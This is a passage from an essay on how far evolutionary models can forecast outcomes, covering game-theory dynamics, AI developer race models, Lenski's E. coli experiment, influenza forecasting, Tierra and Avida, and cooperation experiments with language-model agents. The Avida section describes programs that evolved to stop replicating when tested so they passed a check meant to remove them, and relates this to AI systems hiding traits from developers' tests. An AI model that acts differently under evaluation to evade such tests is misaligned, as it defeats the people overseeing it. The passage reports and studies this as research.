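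*Coalitional stochastic stability* credits the economist Glenn Ellison with pointing out how long these waits can be, and adds that they can be much shorter if a population can move between states in small steps. Suppose the same 100 people stand in a circle and each plays only with their two neighbours. A cooperator with one defecting neighbour earns 2 on average, so defecting is better. If two neighbours defect in the same round, each gives the other a reason to continue, and the people on either side of them join in. With a deviation rate of 1%, such a pair appears about once in 100 rounds, and defection then takes at most about 50 more rounds to spread around the circle.

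The average wait is therefore under 200 rounds in the circle, compared with nearly $10^{27}$ when everyone plays with everyone, even though the payoffs, deviation rate and predicted end state are the same. In a forecast for the next few centuries, the starting point would matter far more than the end state when everyone plays with everyone, but hardly at all in the circle.

### Populations that never settle

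Some populations have no end state. The circling in matching pennies is regular, but slightly more complex games can produce much less orderly behaviour. In *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two Person Game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer studied two players who learn a version of rock-paper-scissors by gradually changing how often they use each move. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, the learning can follow a simple path or be chaotic, depending on where the players start. In the chaotic case, tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. When gains and losses don't balance, the learning can look chaotic for a while before its pattern changes.

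Suppose the gap between a forecast and the real path doubles every ten rounds. An initial error of one in a million then becomes as large as the quantity being forecast in about 200 rounds. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only 100 rounds.

Memory can also change long-run behaviour. According to *Coupled Replicator Equations*, learners who remember everything follow a form of the replicator equation, while learners who gradually forget can fall into regular cycles, irregular bursts or chaos. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer studied two-player games with many possible moves and random payoffs. They found that learning could converge to a single outcome, settle into one of a huge number of possible stable outcomes, or become chaotic.

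Long-run averages can be predictable even when behavior is chaotic. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, players who follow the replicator equation use each move a third of the time on average over a long period, even if their path is chaotic. A forecaster could confidently predict that average, but not what either player will do in round 10,000.

### Assumptions that societies break

When a population does settle, selection may not be the reason. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing and the biologist Murray Cox argue that evolutionary game theory makes restrictive assumptions that many social applications break. In Lansing and Cox (2011), in *The Domain of the Replicators*, they list four:

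- Selection is constant.
- The population has plenty of time to reach its end state.
- The outside environment isn't part of the game.
- Drift, meaning random change in how common each variant is, doesn't matter.

A bag of ten marbles, each a different colour, can illustrate drift. In each draw, someone takes out two marbles at random, throws one away, and puts the other back with an exact copy of it. After 81 draws on average, all the marbles are the same colour, although no colour had an advantage. With 100 marbles, this takes about 9,800 draws. If the final marbles are all blue, someone who saw only those might invent a reason why blue marbles were fitter.

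In a 2003 study, the anthropologist Alexander Bentley and the biologist Matthew Hahn compared the popularity of American baby names in the twentieth century with a model in which parents copy names at random and occasionally invent new ones. As the model predicted, a few names were extremely popular and most were rare. Parents have reasons for choosing names, but those reasons had no detectable effect on the national pattern. Researchers could run the same test on downloads of AI models before concluding that the popular ones have some advantage.

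Lansing and Cox illustrate the role of the environment with rice farming in Bali, where groups of farmers traditionally coordinated when they flooded their fields. Flooding a large area at once deprived pests of their habitat, but if too many groups flooded together, there wasn't enough water. In the 1970s, planners encouraged farmers to grow a faster-growing variety of rice and to plant as often as possible. Harvests improved for a year or two, but then pests multiplied and water ran short. Harvests recovered only after the farmers returned to coordinated planting. A game in which each farmer's success depends only on the other farmers' choices would have left out the pests and the water.

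In a comment on Lansing and Cox's article, Bentley and Hahn add that many of these models describe two players with two options, whereas in real societies many people choose among countless options and often just copy one another. They suspect that copying without much discrimination has become even more common online. But they warn that a pattern that fits random copying doesn't rule out selection, because some kinds of selection produce the same pattern.

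Another commenter, the geneticist Evelyne Heyer, doubts that the most successful cultural trait usually becomes the most common. In Quebec, people from large families tended to have large families themselves, but so many had small ones that large families never became the most common.

The anthropologist Eric Alden Smith defends the models in the same set of comments. He points out that many evolutionary games don't assume constant selection, since payoffs change with the mix of strategies, and that many researchers already include drift. He also argues that a model can explain a lot even when its assumptions don't strictly hold. He is right about constant selection, because selection changes direction at 75% in the cooperation game above. The assumption about time is harder to defend, because a society's technology and institutions may change long before it nears the predicted end state.

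### A race between AI developers

A model of AI development has the same sensitivity. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes developers racing through a fixed number of rounds towards a powerful AI system. In each round, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and work faster. Developers share a modest income from their products in every round, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A developer that skips precautions may lose its income for a round if caught, and may also suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

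Developers tend to copy strategies that earn more. Some strategies are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are conditionally safe, meaning they start safe and then copy the rival's previous move.

If the race is short, the prize matters much more than product income. Let $p$ be the probability that an unsafe developer suffers the setback and $s$ its speed relative to a safe one. When all developers are unsafe, they finish sooner but sometimes lose everything, so their average winnings per round are $s(1-p)$ times what they would be if everyone were safe. Developers as a group therefore do better with safety if

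$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

But safety spreads only if it earns more against an even mix of the two strategies. A safe developer wins half the prize on average against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. Apart from its speed and the risk of a setback, an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one, three times as much in total. Safety therefore spreads only if $1 > 3s(1-p)$, or

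$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

These thresholds are 33% and 78% when unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Between the two thresholds, unsafe development spreads even though all developers would earn more if everyone were safe, so regulation that enforces safety helps them. The same regulation makes developers worse off below 33% and is unnecessary above 78%.

If the race is very long, product income matters more than the prize, and the advice can reverse. The table uses the paper's payoff formulas with a 40% chance of a setback, a 10% chance of detection per round, a prize of 10,000, a shared product income of 4 per round and a safety cost of 1.

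| | Race of 100 rounds | Race of 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round if all are safe | 51 | 1.0 |
| Average earnings per round if all are unsafe | 46 | 1.2 |
| Behaviour that tends to spread | Unsafe | Conditionally safe |
| Policy that raises developers' earnings | Enforce safety | Encourage risk-taking |

By the same formulas, unsafe development becomes more profitable for the group at about 2,700 rounds, but conditional safety starts to spread only at about 14,000. Between those two points, developers behave unsafely and earn more by doing so, and regulation in either direction would reduce their earnings. Nobody knows how many rounds the real race has or what a round would correspond to.

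Two assumptions weaken the advice to encourage risk-taking. The model counts only developers' earnings, so it leaves out any harm to the public. Its formulas also never expose a conditionally safe developer to the setback when it faces an unsafe rival, even though it is unsafe in every round after the first. If it ran the same risk as its rival, conditional safety would spread in the long race only when the chance of a setback was above about 50%, instead of about 25%. Safety also becomes the better outcome for developers at almost exactly that higher threshold, so the reason to encourage risk would nearly disappear at this level of detection.

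### Later versions of the race

Later versions of the model have changed who competes with whom and what developers can promise one another. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) puts developers on a network where each competes only with those it is linked to. The results hardly change if all developers have similar numbers of links, but if some have many more than others, unsafe development is less successful and there is less need for regulation.

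*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) addresses the risk that regulators will enforce safety where doing so does more harm than good. It studies a scheme in which developers can choose to make binding agreements to act safely and face a penalty if they break them. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that this scheme produces high levels of the most beneficial behaviour under all the conditions studied. This result assumes that somebody can detect broken agreements and enforce the penalties.

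*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a version of the race in pairs, without knowing when it would end. Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. A player who was always unsafe and finished first, or tied for first, had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People were more likely to be unsafe if their rival had just been unsafe, and falling behind also tended to make them less safe. These patterns came from exploratory analysis, so they need to be tested again on new data.

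To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model that included a strategy missing from the 2019 version, in which a player starts unsafe and then copies the rival. With strong selection, this strategy became the most common at a risk of 60%. Always being unsafe was most common at a risk of 10%, and conditional safety at 90%.

The model fitted people's behaviour best when selection was very weak and players often tried strategies at random. At the best-fitting strength of selection, a player would switch to a strategy that earned 10 points more only 52.5% of the time, barely more often than chance. Under strong selection, the player would almost always switch. The model therefore predicts a clear winner when selection is strong, but a population spread over several strategies when it is weak.

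Replacing the people with AI agents introduces another sensitive assumption. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the race and found no common strategy among them. Some models could recall the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the expected payoffs. Presenting the same game in an equivalent form could also change their choices. A forecast based on simulated developers may therefore depend on the wording of the instructions.

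### What survives a change of assumptions

Bergin and Lipman suggest two ways to read their theorem. One is that adding random deviations is a futile way to narrow down long-run predictions. The other is that economists need to study why people deviate and how often. The second seems more useful, because the theory shows what to look for. In the game with 100 players, someone who wants to know whether cooperation would last should compare how often people deviate when most others cooperate with how often they deviate when most others defect. Without the model, the importance of that comparison wouldn't be obvious.

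Models can also support conclusions that don't depend on exact numbers. In the short race, $1 - 1/(3s)$ is larger than $1 - 1/s$ for any speed advantage, so there is always some range of risk in which unsafe development spreads against the developers' own interests. Han and colleagues found that this range persists when developers share the damage from a setback, and that it widens with more developers. Uneven networks weaken this effect, and enforceable commitments can overcome it. A regulator would therefore have good reason to work on making commitments enforceable, even without knowing the speed advantage or the exact risk.

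Two people who disagree about regulating AI may find that they agree about the risk of a setback but disagree about how long the race will last. They could then look for evidence about its length. Lo and Zhao used random combinations of parameters in a similar way, to show which unknown values most affected their thresholds.

The biologist Jon Wilkins and Peter Godfrey-Smith suggest, in another comment on Lansing and Cox's article, that explanations based on selection work best at intermediate timescales. Over a few generations, chance and the details of inheritance can matter more than selection. Over very long periods, outcomes depend heavily on which variants happened to arise, which a model of selection among known variants can't predict. Predictions about end states usually concern these very long periods, which is a reason to trust them less than predictions about which existing variants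 will spread next.

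## Evolutionary forecasts put to the test

Researchers test an evolutionary forecast by recording it and waiting to see whether it comes true. Too little time has passed to test most claims about AI this way, but they have already tested some forecasts about bacteria, viruses and self-copying programs, because these reproduce quickly.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put the same strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* into twelve flasks, and the experiment is still running. Every day, someone moves 1% of each population into fresh broth containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations, and then run out of glucose. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample, which they can later revive to compete with its descendants. They measure fitness as the ratio of the descendants' growth rate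 to the ancestors' in the same broth.

Biologists in the 1990s might have expected the bacteria to stop improving after a few thousand generations, according to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*. They kept improving. In *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2013), Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to 50,000 generations of measurements, a hyperbola and a power law:

$$w = 1 + \frac{0.7007\,t}{t+4431} \qquad\text{and}\qquad w = (0.00515\,t+1)^{0.0950}.$$

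Here $w$ is fitness relative to the ancestor and $t$ is the number of generations. Both curves rise fast and then flatten, and at generation 20,000 they differ by only about 1%. But the hyperbola has an end state, because fitness can never exceed 1.70, while the power law keeps rising without limit, though very slowly. It reaches a fitness of 2 only around generation 286,000, nearly 120 years after the start.

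When Wiser and colleagues fitted the curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted the later measurements accurately, while the hyperbola's predictions were too low. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) extended the test to generation 60,000, beyond the data used to fit either curve, with more than 1,100 new competitions using nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the hyperbola predicted a fitness gain of 1.3% and the power law predicted 3.9%, but the bacteria gained 5.1%. A gain of that size from either curve's value at generation 40,000 takes fitness above 1.70, the hyperbola's supposed ceiling.

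The power law's forecast was also somewhat low, by just enough to be statistically significant. It's still an impressive forecast, and there is a mechanism behind it. Wiser and colleagues derived a power law from a model in which helpful mutations help less in bacteria that are already fit, and lineages with different helpful mutations compete with one another. The model also predicted that populations with unusually high mutation rates would improve faster, which they did. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* (Passagem-Santos, Zacarias and Perfeito, 2018) found that a related model predicts how fast several other species adapt.

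### The population that learned to eat citrate

Lenski's broth also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After some 31,000 generations, bacteria in one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to eat it. Their descendants took over that population and diversified. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that after 30 years, it was still the only one of the twelve to have evolved this ability.

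A forecaster could not have foreseen this from the fitness curve, and the absence of earlier cases wouldn't have helped much either. By generation 30,000, the twelve populations had gone through a combined 360,000 generations without producing a citrate eater. That record is consistent with any rate from zero to one in 120,000 generations. A forecaster could therefore have defended any probability from zero to about 63% that at least one population would produce a citrate eater over the next 10,000 generations.

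Even that range assumes a constant rate. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation*, restarted the successful population from frozen samples of different ages. Citrate eaters evolved again, but only from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later, so earlier mutations had apparently made the change easier. Leon and colleagues argue that the population also had to keep this potential until competition eased, because a bacterium that could eat citrate only poorly had little chance while other mutations still offered large advantages.

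The same innovation can arise almost routinely under other conditions. In 2016 Van Hofwegen and colleagues grew *E. coli* with plenty of citrate and very little else to eat, and obtained 46 independent mutants that could eat citrate, some within about a dozen generations. How predictable the trait is therefore depends on the environment as well as the organism.

Lenski and colleagues left three of the twelve populations, including the citrate eaters, out of their 2015 test because the standard competitions no longer worked on them. That was sensible, but it means the test supports the power law only for populations that had not changed so drastically.

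### Influenza a year ahead

The World Health Organization recommends strains for the Northern Hemisphere's winter influenza vaccine each February, because manufacturers need months to make it. Forecasts of which strains will circulate therefore have to stay accurate for most of a year.

Łuksza and Lässig (2014), in *A Predictive Fitness Model for Influenza*, predicted how the strains of H3N2, a fast-changing type of influenza, would shift from one winter to the next. They estimated each strain's fitness from the gene for one surface protein. The estimate rose with mutations in the parts that antibodies recognise, because fewer people are immune to the altered virus, and fell with mutations elsewhere in the protein, which tend to do damage. They then predicted each lineage's growth from its fitness relative to the average, as in the replicator equation. *Concepts and methods for predicting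 viral evolution* (2024) explains that random drift hardly matters for large influenza lineages, so the equation is a reasonable guide as long as the fitness estimates hold. On past seasons, Łuksza and Lässig's model correctly predicted growth for about 93% of the lineages that grew and decline for about 76% of those that shrank.

*Predicting evolution from the shape of genealogical trees* (2014) presents a rival method that doesn't consider what the mutations do. It looks for strains whose recent ancestors have branched unusually often, which suggests that they are fit. In 16 of 19 years, its choice resembled the next season's viruses better than a typical current strain did, and in about 30% of cases it was close to the best possible choice. In many years it picked nearly the same virus as Łuksza and Lässig's model.

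Selection may explain less of these results than it seems to. In *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses* (2021), Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues followed individual mutations as they spread. The best predictor of whether a mutation would take over was how common it already was, as one would expect without selection. Frequent branching was a poor predictor of which mutations would spread. Choosing strains by their branching still gave good representatives of the future population, mainly because it favoured typical strains, which are fairly safe choices.

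Forecasters have since added laboratory measurements of how well antibodies recognise each strain, which improved predictions. *Inferring and Predicting Clade-Level Relative Transmission Fitness in Seasonal Influenza A* (2026) applies deep learning to the relative growth rates of whole lineages. Such forecasts still cover only the near future, and even these can be wrong. The strain now called 3C.2a was rare in February 2014, but by the following winter it and similar strains caused most H3N2 illness in the United States. The vaccine reduced the risk of needing a doctor that winter by only about 19%.

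In the replicator equation, errors in the fitness estimates eventually affect the forecast less as the horizon lengthens, although one might expect them to accumulate. Suppose a lineage makes up 10% of infections, and the ratio of its infections to all others grows by a factor of between 4.5 and 12 each year. After one year its share could be from 33% to 57%. After three years it would be between 91% and 99.5%, so the longer forecast looks safer.

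Real forecasts get worse with time because the set of competitors changes. In the autumn of 2021, the Delta variant of the COVID-19 virus accounted for nearly all sequenced cases, and the equation would have predicted that it would stay dominant. Omicron, which scientists identified that November, came from a different branch of the family tree and displaced Delta within a few months. The influenza that caused the 2009 pandemic came from pigs, so no model of the human strains then in circulation could have included it.

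The environment changes too. A successful strain lowers its own fitness by leaving people immune. One branch of influenza, B/Yamagata, seems to have vanished in 2020, when measures against COVID-19 interrupted its spread.

### Tierra and Avida

Müller and colleagues cite Tierra as evidence that self-copying programs reliably evolve to cheat. The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra in about 1990 and placed a single program of 80 instructions in a simulated computer's memory. The program copied itself, with random errors altering the copies, until the memory was full. A routine called the reaper then deleted old and faulty programs to make room. Ray set no goal, so a program's fitness was its success at leaving copies.

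The programs evolved strategies that Ray had not written. Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared that had lost the code for copying and survived by running their neighbours' copying code. Some full-length programs became resistant to these parasites, while others captured the parasites' processing time and used it to copy themselves. Later, groups of programs evolved that could reproduce only by cooperating, followed by cheats that exploited them. Elsewhere, a complete program shrank to 22 instructions.

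He had, however, written the rules that allowed them. Programs in Tierra couldn't overwrite one another, but they could read and run one another's code. In Avida, a similar system that Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown began developing in 1993, each program normally has its own protected memory, so parasites like Tierra's can't arise unless researchers add a way to infect other programs. Tierra is therefore good evidence that parasitism will evolve where the rules permit it. For AI agents, the corresponding rules are those that determine which files, accounts and computers they can reach.

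Avida also lets researchers rerun history. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) rewarded programs with extra processing time for performing logical operations. The hardest was to compare two numbers and report which of their binary digits matched. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations earned smaller rewards, but in none of 50 when only the hardest operation was rewarded. From these results, a forecaster could estimate reasonably well the odds that another population would evolve it, but not which mutations it would use. Repeated runs make innovations more predictable, but AI has had only one history.

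*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes the episode most relevant to AI, which happened by accident. Ofria wanted to stop Avida's programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he tested the mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates still kept rising, because the programs had evolved to respond to the test's particular inputs by not copying themselves at all, so they passed. Ofria then changed the inputs to match those of the main environment. Certain tasks sped up the programs' copying, and the programs evolved to perform these tasks only some of the time, which gave them a chance of passing the test.

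The programs in Avida were short lists of simple instructions, so they got past Ofria's test without wanting to fool him. This weakens Boudry and Friederich's objection that an AI must already have selfish aims before it can hide them from its developers. A test that deletes some variants favours whichever ones pass, including any that still have the trait it was meant to remove. But we can't infer from the episode how often this happens, because people collected these anecdotes for being surprising and nobody collected the tests that worked. Ofria's programs also evolved for a great many generations under a fixed test, whereas an AI company can change its tests between models.

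These enclosed worlds can show one way a behaviour could evolve and which rules allow or prevent it. They are much less useful for estimating when AI systems will develop the behaviour that way. Tierra doesn't support forecasts of endless progress either. Ray later ran it across a network of computers, hoping for an explosion of complexity like the one that produced most major groups of animals, but no such explosion occurred.

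### Cooperation passed between generations

Experiments with language models are closer to AI in use. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve agents play a donation game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round, one member of each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives double that amount. Donors see some of what their partner and their partner's earlier partners gave, so agents can earn a reputation for generosity. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survive, and six new agents write their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies.

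Vallinder and Hughes ran this for ten generations, five times for each of three models, and the results differed by model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average wealth rose, which means the agents gave more. With GPT-4o, it fell slightly in all five runs. In several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose for a while and then collapsed. The pattern was the same when recipients got 1.5 or 3 times the donation instead of double.

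Even the result for Claude was unreliable, since cooperation failed to develop in two of its five runs. In those two, the first generation gave away 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that initial generosity must pass a threshold for cooperation to develop, like the dividing line between two stable states in the cooperation game. They may be right, but even if initial generosity made no difference, the three successful runs would be the three most generous by chance one time in ten. A run with Claude cost about $10, so it would be cheap to settle the question with more runs.

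It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. These differences arose in transmission rather than selection, and Vallinder and Hughes had no control without selection to measure their effect. The outcome also depends on the game. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents on various networks played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 100 generations. Cooperation lasted, though its stability depended on the network and the prompt language (English, French or Hindi).

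### Pairs and crowds

In another series of experiments, models write whole strategies instead of choosing each move. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and simulated how the three types would spread. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated this with the newer models GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each simulated population had twelve agents, four of each type, and ran until one type had taken over. Each combination of model and prompting style had 500 runs.

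If no type had an advantage, each would win a third of the time. Aggressive strategies won between 2% and 27% of runs, so they did worse than chance with every model. Cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations, but sometimes by only one or two percentage points over neutral ones.

The starting mix of agents also mattered. When eight of the twelve agents began as aggressive and a tenth of all moves were flipped at random, aggressive strategies won 52% to 77% of the time, compared with the 67% expected by chance.

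Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, extended the test to four Chinese models. With a direct prompt, aggressive strategies won 1% of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a significant difference. Cooperative strategies won most often in only six of twelve combinations, but this rose to nine when a different model translated the written strategies into code. Aggression has therefore continued to fail across eight newer models, while cooperation's lead over neutrality depends partly on which model translates the strategies.

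Results are much worse in larger groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each picked one of three models and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. Users tended to copy others who earned more. The study scored the total payoff after 2,000 generations on a scale from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

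| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared fund | 65% | 4% |
| Paying to prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Selfish instructions dominated all three games in groups of 64. This may be consistent with the results for pairs. An agent in a pair can punish a partner who defects by defecting in return, but in a large anonymous group the same response also hurts everyone who cooperated. Boyd and Richerson argued in 1988 that this makes reciprocity hard to sustain in large groups, so evolutionary theory correctly predicted the direction of the effect.

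A ranking of models would have transferred less well. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models in Zúñiga Bolívar's first study, but in groups of 64, its selfish strategies made up 65% of the population in the shared-fund game and 80% in the disaster game. Willis, Zhao and colleagues call their analysis "structural rather than predictive", which seems fair because their users never stay with a model out of habit and copy one another only on the basis of payoffs.

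Adding just one or two agents to a population can change which AI model evolution is predicted to favour. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five AI models in a game where six players each hold 40 units and pay into a pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, everyone may lose what they have left. They then used the payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents copied higher earners. In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to pay less than its partners and often stopped paying in the last round. When the risk of loss was moderate or high, selection in a population of 30 instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which paid exactly its share. The result switched at a population of seven or eight. It could also change if selection was weak or if one of the five models was removed.

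The outcome also depends on who competes with whom. Huynh and colleagues cite an experiment by Celiktemel and others in which evolving prompts became uncooperative when individual agents competed, but stayed cooperative when selection acted on groups.

### Conventions among language models

Conventions are a simpler case, because nobody gains by breaking them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents from a population of 24. Each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters and earned points if the two choices matched. The agents remembered their last five encounters but didn't know they belonged to a population. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the whole population settled on one letter within about 15 rounds, while Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 also reached agreement.

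An existing mathematical model of how people form conventions matched the course of this agreement well, but it was less useful for predicting which letter would win. If all the letters were equivalent, each should win equally often, but some won much more than others, and the favourites differed between language models. Testing agents one at a time didn't always reveal the bias. Agents choosing between Q and M showed no significant preference at first, but populations of them favoured one letter because the agents reacted differently to the same history depending on the letter involved.

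Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the losing letter, to see how many it would take to overturn a convention. In an earlier experiment with people, about 25% of the group was enough. Among the language models, the figure ranged from 2% for the weaker letter with Llama 3 to 67% for the stronger letter with Llama 2. With Llama 3.1, populations abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. Measuring the tipping point for one model would therefore have been little help in predicting it for another.

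Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models' training data may have included descriptions of this well-known game, so they could be reproducing the expected result. Ashery's team responds in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) by pointing to the collective biases and the tipping points. This answer is reasonable because familiarity with the game could explain why the agents agree, but it less easily explains why 2% can overturn one convention while another takes 67%. The objection still matters for forecasting because agents in use will face situations that no textbook describes.

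The market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues suggests that a better forecast would need to measure how traits are correlated. Charging agents for each token made them less accurate, although accuracy itself had no price. Token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across 1,751 agents (1 would be a perfect correlation). The correlation was nearly as strong in the control without selection, so it comes from the model, not the market. Someone who had measured it beforehand could have used Lande's equation to predict that accuracy would fall. But Pilgrim and colleagues tested only one model, and the correlation might be different in another.

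### When forecasts succeed

The bacterial forecast covered 20,000 generations, while influenza forecasts cover only about 120, if each infected person passes the virus on after roughly three days. So the number of generations doesn't determine how far ahead evolution can be predicted. Lenski's bacteria grew in the same broth every day, and most new mutations made small differences that averaged out. Influenza spreads among people whose immunity has changed since the previous winter, and a single new strain can take over within a year.

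The table compares the conditions behind these forecasts with those for claims about AI several decades ahead.

| Condition | Bacterial fitness | Influenza next winter | AI in several decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases to learn from | Twelve populations | Decades of winters | One short history |
| Measured fitness | Yes, in direct competitions | Yes, from genes and growth | Hardly any |
| Stable surroundings | Yes | Roughly, for a year | No |
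| Known competitors | No, but small mutations average out | Mostly | No |
| Chance to check and correct | Yes | Every year | Only after decades |

Time will partly fix AI's lack of past cases, and better records would help researchers measure fitness. The changing surroundings and unknown competitors are harder problems. Engineers make large changes on purpose, so the citrate-eating bacteria and Omicron are probably better comparisons for AI than the small mutations that average out in Lenski's flasks. Turchin's simulation of empires doesn't solve these problems, because it matched the past only after researchers supplied the history of farming and cavalry.

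Some trends in AI are as regular as the bacterial one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a model's error in predicting text falls as a power law when developers increase its size, data and computing power. Such curves have helped companies plan large training runs. But like the fitness curve, they describe an average and not what produces it. Researchers can't tell from a low prediction error whether a model can find security flaws or will deceive its evaluators, which are the traits that matter in the dispute over selfish AI.

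The claims about AI that come closest to meeting the conditions are much narrower than those in that dispute. Developers can keep exact copies of a model, much as Lenski keeps frozen bacteria, and test how its variants evolve under fixed rules. They could repeat the experiment with every new model to see which results still hold.

Outside the laboratory, researchers could use Hugging Face's records to predict which existing open models will have the most new descendants over the next year, publish the prediction, and score it when the year ends. The natural baseline is a forecast that every model's share will stay the same. If the evolutionary forecast was more accurate at one year, researchers could try two years and then five, until it was no more accurate than the baseline.
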